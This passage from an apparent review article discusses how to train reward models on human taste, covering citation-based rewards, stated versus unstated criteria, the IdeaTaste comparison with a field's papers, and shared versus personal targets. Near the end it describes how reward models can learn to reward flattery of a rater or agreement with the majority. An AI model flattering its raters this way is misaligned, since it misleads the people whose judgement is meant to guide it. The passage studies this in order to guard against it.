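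The team used one of its smaller citation-trained models as a reward for training another model to propose research ideas. Three large language models, deciding by majority vote, preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's in 81.5% of cases. With an untrained version of the reward model, the figure was still 73.0%, so citation data account for only part of the improvement. Nobody carried out the proposed research. The result shows only that other language models preferred the ideas, and those models may share the reward model's preferences.

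Training on citations probably favours ideas that many people can use soon over good work in small fields or work whose value takes years to emerge. Tong and colleagues acknowledge the problem of delayed impact and suggest modelling how citations change over time.

### What stated criteria leave out

Many laboratories train on written criteria instead of raw verdicts, because criteria are easier to inspect and a language model can apply them cheaply. Spangher and colleagues used their collection of 317 million judgements to estimate how much of a community's preference such criteria can capture. They defined 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, such as whether a project merged a code change or how many votes a story received, and split each recorded preference into four parts:

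preference = checkable part + statable part + unstated shared part + noise and personal preference

The checkable part is what a program can test, such as whether a code change breaks existing tests. The statable part is what people can describe for a language model to judge, such as whether a change has a single clear purpose. The unstated shared part is whatever else a model can predict after training directly on the texts and the community's choices.

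The researchers used automated methods to propose as many useful criteria as they could find, then trained one model on scores for those criteria and another on both the scores and the full text. On votes for Reddit stories, the criteria-only model ranked a successful story above an unsuccessful one 66.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the full model. Since chance is 50%, the criteria captured 16.5 of the full model's 29.2 points above chance, or 57% of the preference it could predict.

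Some of the rest might come from irrelevant clues, such as a story's length or when someone posted it. After correcting for these clues in various ways, Spangher and colleagues estimate the unstated part of this task at 34% to 43%. Accuracy levelled off when they raised the number of criteria from 8 to 144, so adding more criteria would probably not close the gap.

The criteria behind experts' selections were easier to put into words than those behind crowds' votes. For fiction, a model using only stated criteria predicted editors' best-of lists as well as the full model did. In academic work, stated criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. These results seem to contradict the idea that expert taste is especially hard to put into words, but experts' selections were often also the hardest to predict, so experts may have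 used knowledge that neither model had.

The researchers then tested using the stated criteria to choose among new texts. For each prompt, language models generated 18 responses, which the researchers pooled with human ones. The text that the full model ranked highest was at about the 70th percentile in the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top text was at only about the 60th percentile in the full model's. A random choice would average the 50th. The full model's top texts therefore tended to satisfy the stated criteria too, but the criteria model's top texts fell further short by the full model's measure.

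In the stories, the criteria model gave more weight to rising action, a strong payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave more to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model's top choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, and the full model's was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's top choice about tenth out of 22.

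Spangher and colleagues interpret this as a warning that rewarding stated criteria will push models away from unstated preferences. However, they only ranked finished texts and did not train a model on either reward, and no person judged the generated texts. Tests on human writing with known results give some support. When the two models chose different papers, the full model's choice was the more cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria model's. For story votes, the ratio was only 1.5.

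The four-part split treats personal preference as error, so it cannot represent a stable minority taste. For example, if the 40% of editors would always choose story B, the split would still count their preference as error. The full model estimates what a community shares, and its success does not show that the remaining disagreement is random.

### Comparison with a whole community

A record of winners treats each choice separately, so a model trained on it could earn a high reward by repeating one popular kind of idea. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a whole set of proposals together. It gives language models a research area's literature up to the end of 2025 and compares the proposals they write with the area's papers from 2026. A set scores well if it covers many of the different ideas that researchers pursued, so approaches from several camps can count.

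The study collected more than 90,000 proposals from six models in four areas of computer science. It measured how often the proposals drew on the same literature as the 2026 papers and how often they shared the same problem, motivation, approach or research plan. It then compared this overlap with the overlap among the papers themselves. The proposals reached about 26% of the papers' level on literature and 18% on ideas. The models often identified the problems that researchers worked on, but seldom proposed the same way of solving them.

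The sets usually held 300 proposals, while each area had 1,136 to 5,188 papers, so the papers had more chances to match one another. But in tests with two of the models that used as many proposals as papers, scores still stayed well below the human level.

Proposals that matched no paper seem to have been mostly weaker, rather than good ideas that the field had overlooked. Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers assess 192 proposals and papers without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 100 for expected success, proposals that matched a paper scored 54, compared with 69 for the papers they matched. Proposals without a match scored 47, compared with 72 for papers that no proposal had matched.

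Two things could have exaggerated the difference. Before writing the papers, researchers could drop approaches that had failed. Reviewers also correctly identified 86% of the proposals as machine-written, so a general dislike of machine writing could have lowered the proposals' scores.

Matching the research community's ideas would be a poor reward by itself. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, matched the largest number of human ideas but received the lowest ratings, averaging 22.5 overall, compared with 49.5 for the papers. A proposal can repeat a familiar problem and motivation and still be badly thought out. The measure also favors ideas that many people publish, so a small camp has little influence unless the laboratory deliberately gives it more weight.

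### One shared target or several

The evidence on personal models favours starting with a shared target. Most of what current models can predict about one expert also helps to predict others, and models still miss much of what experts have in common. A shared target can also draw on more data, and averaging removes noise that a personal target would keep.

But even a perfect shared model would fail to predict the smaller camp's verdicts whenever experts split into the same two camps. Suppose editors agree on three-quarters of pairs and two fixed camps split 60–40 on the rest. A perfect shared model matches 90% of all verdicts (75 + 0.6 × 25). Two perfect models, one for each camp, match 100% if every editor gets the right one, and 95% if the laboratory assigns 80% of editors correctly. The advantage disappears if only 60% are assigned correctly. At 80%, it also disappears if each camp's model,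 having less data, gets more than about one in 15 of the agreed pairs wrong. Training both models on all the agreed pairs, and using separate verdicts only for the contested ones, would reduce those errors.

Someone has to decide which camp a model serves. A magazine can reasonably choose for itself, because it already has a house style and answers to its readers. The developer of a general-purpose writing model has no such basis for choosing, so it could let users choose between tastes, provided they can understand the descriptions. Inferring the camp from a user's behaviour is more convenient but harder to check, and a few choices may reflect only a passing mood. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce the acceptable alternatives to a single target at the last step.

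A reward model trained to predict one expert's ratings can also learn to reward flattery. A researcher may give high ratings to proposals that extend her own papers or confirm her favourite theory, and the model will learn to reward both. Having her rate the same proposals again would not reveal the problem, because her preference would probably last. *TIGER* includes a partial safeguard, a language model that rewrites each idea in neutral words before the reward model scores it. Rewriting can remove praise and exaggerated claims, but it leaves a flattering idea intact. The laboratory could also ask another expert with similar taste, but no stake in the theory, to judge the same proposals.

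Training a reward model to predict one verdict shared by all raters reduces flattery aimed at a single person, but not flattery that works on everyone. If most raters like answers that agree with them, a model trained on the majority verdict will learn to reward agreement.

Averaging scores, penalising variance and filtering for agreement all favour conventional stories over experimental ones, so they can lead a reward model to prefer work that offends no one and that few people love. A laboratory that wants bolder work could reward the highest score from any sizeable camp of experts, provided the story has no faults that all camps recognise. The condition matters because careless or obscure work can also divide experts. Unusual proposals received weak reviews in *IdeaTaste*, which suggests that novelty alone deserves no bonus.

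*TIGER* and the system by Fan and colleagues combine shared standards with personal preferences, which is probably the most practical arrangement for now. The shared part can learn from many people and rule out works with clear faults, and the personal part can choose among the rest. When the laboratory doesn't know a user's taste, the writing model can offer two stories and let the user choose. Generating the second story takes little extra work, and the laboratory can record the choice as that user's judgment.
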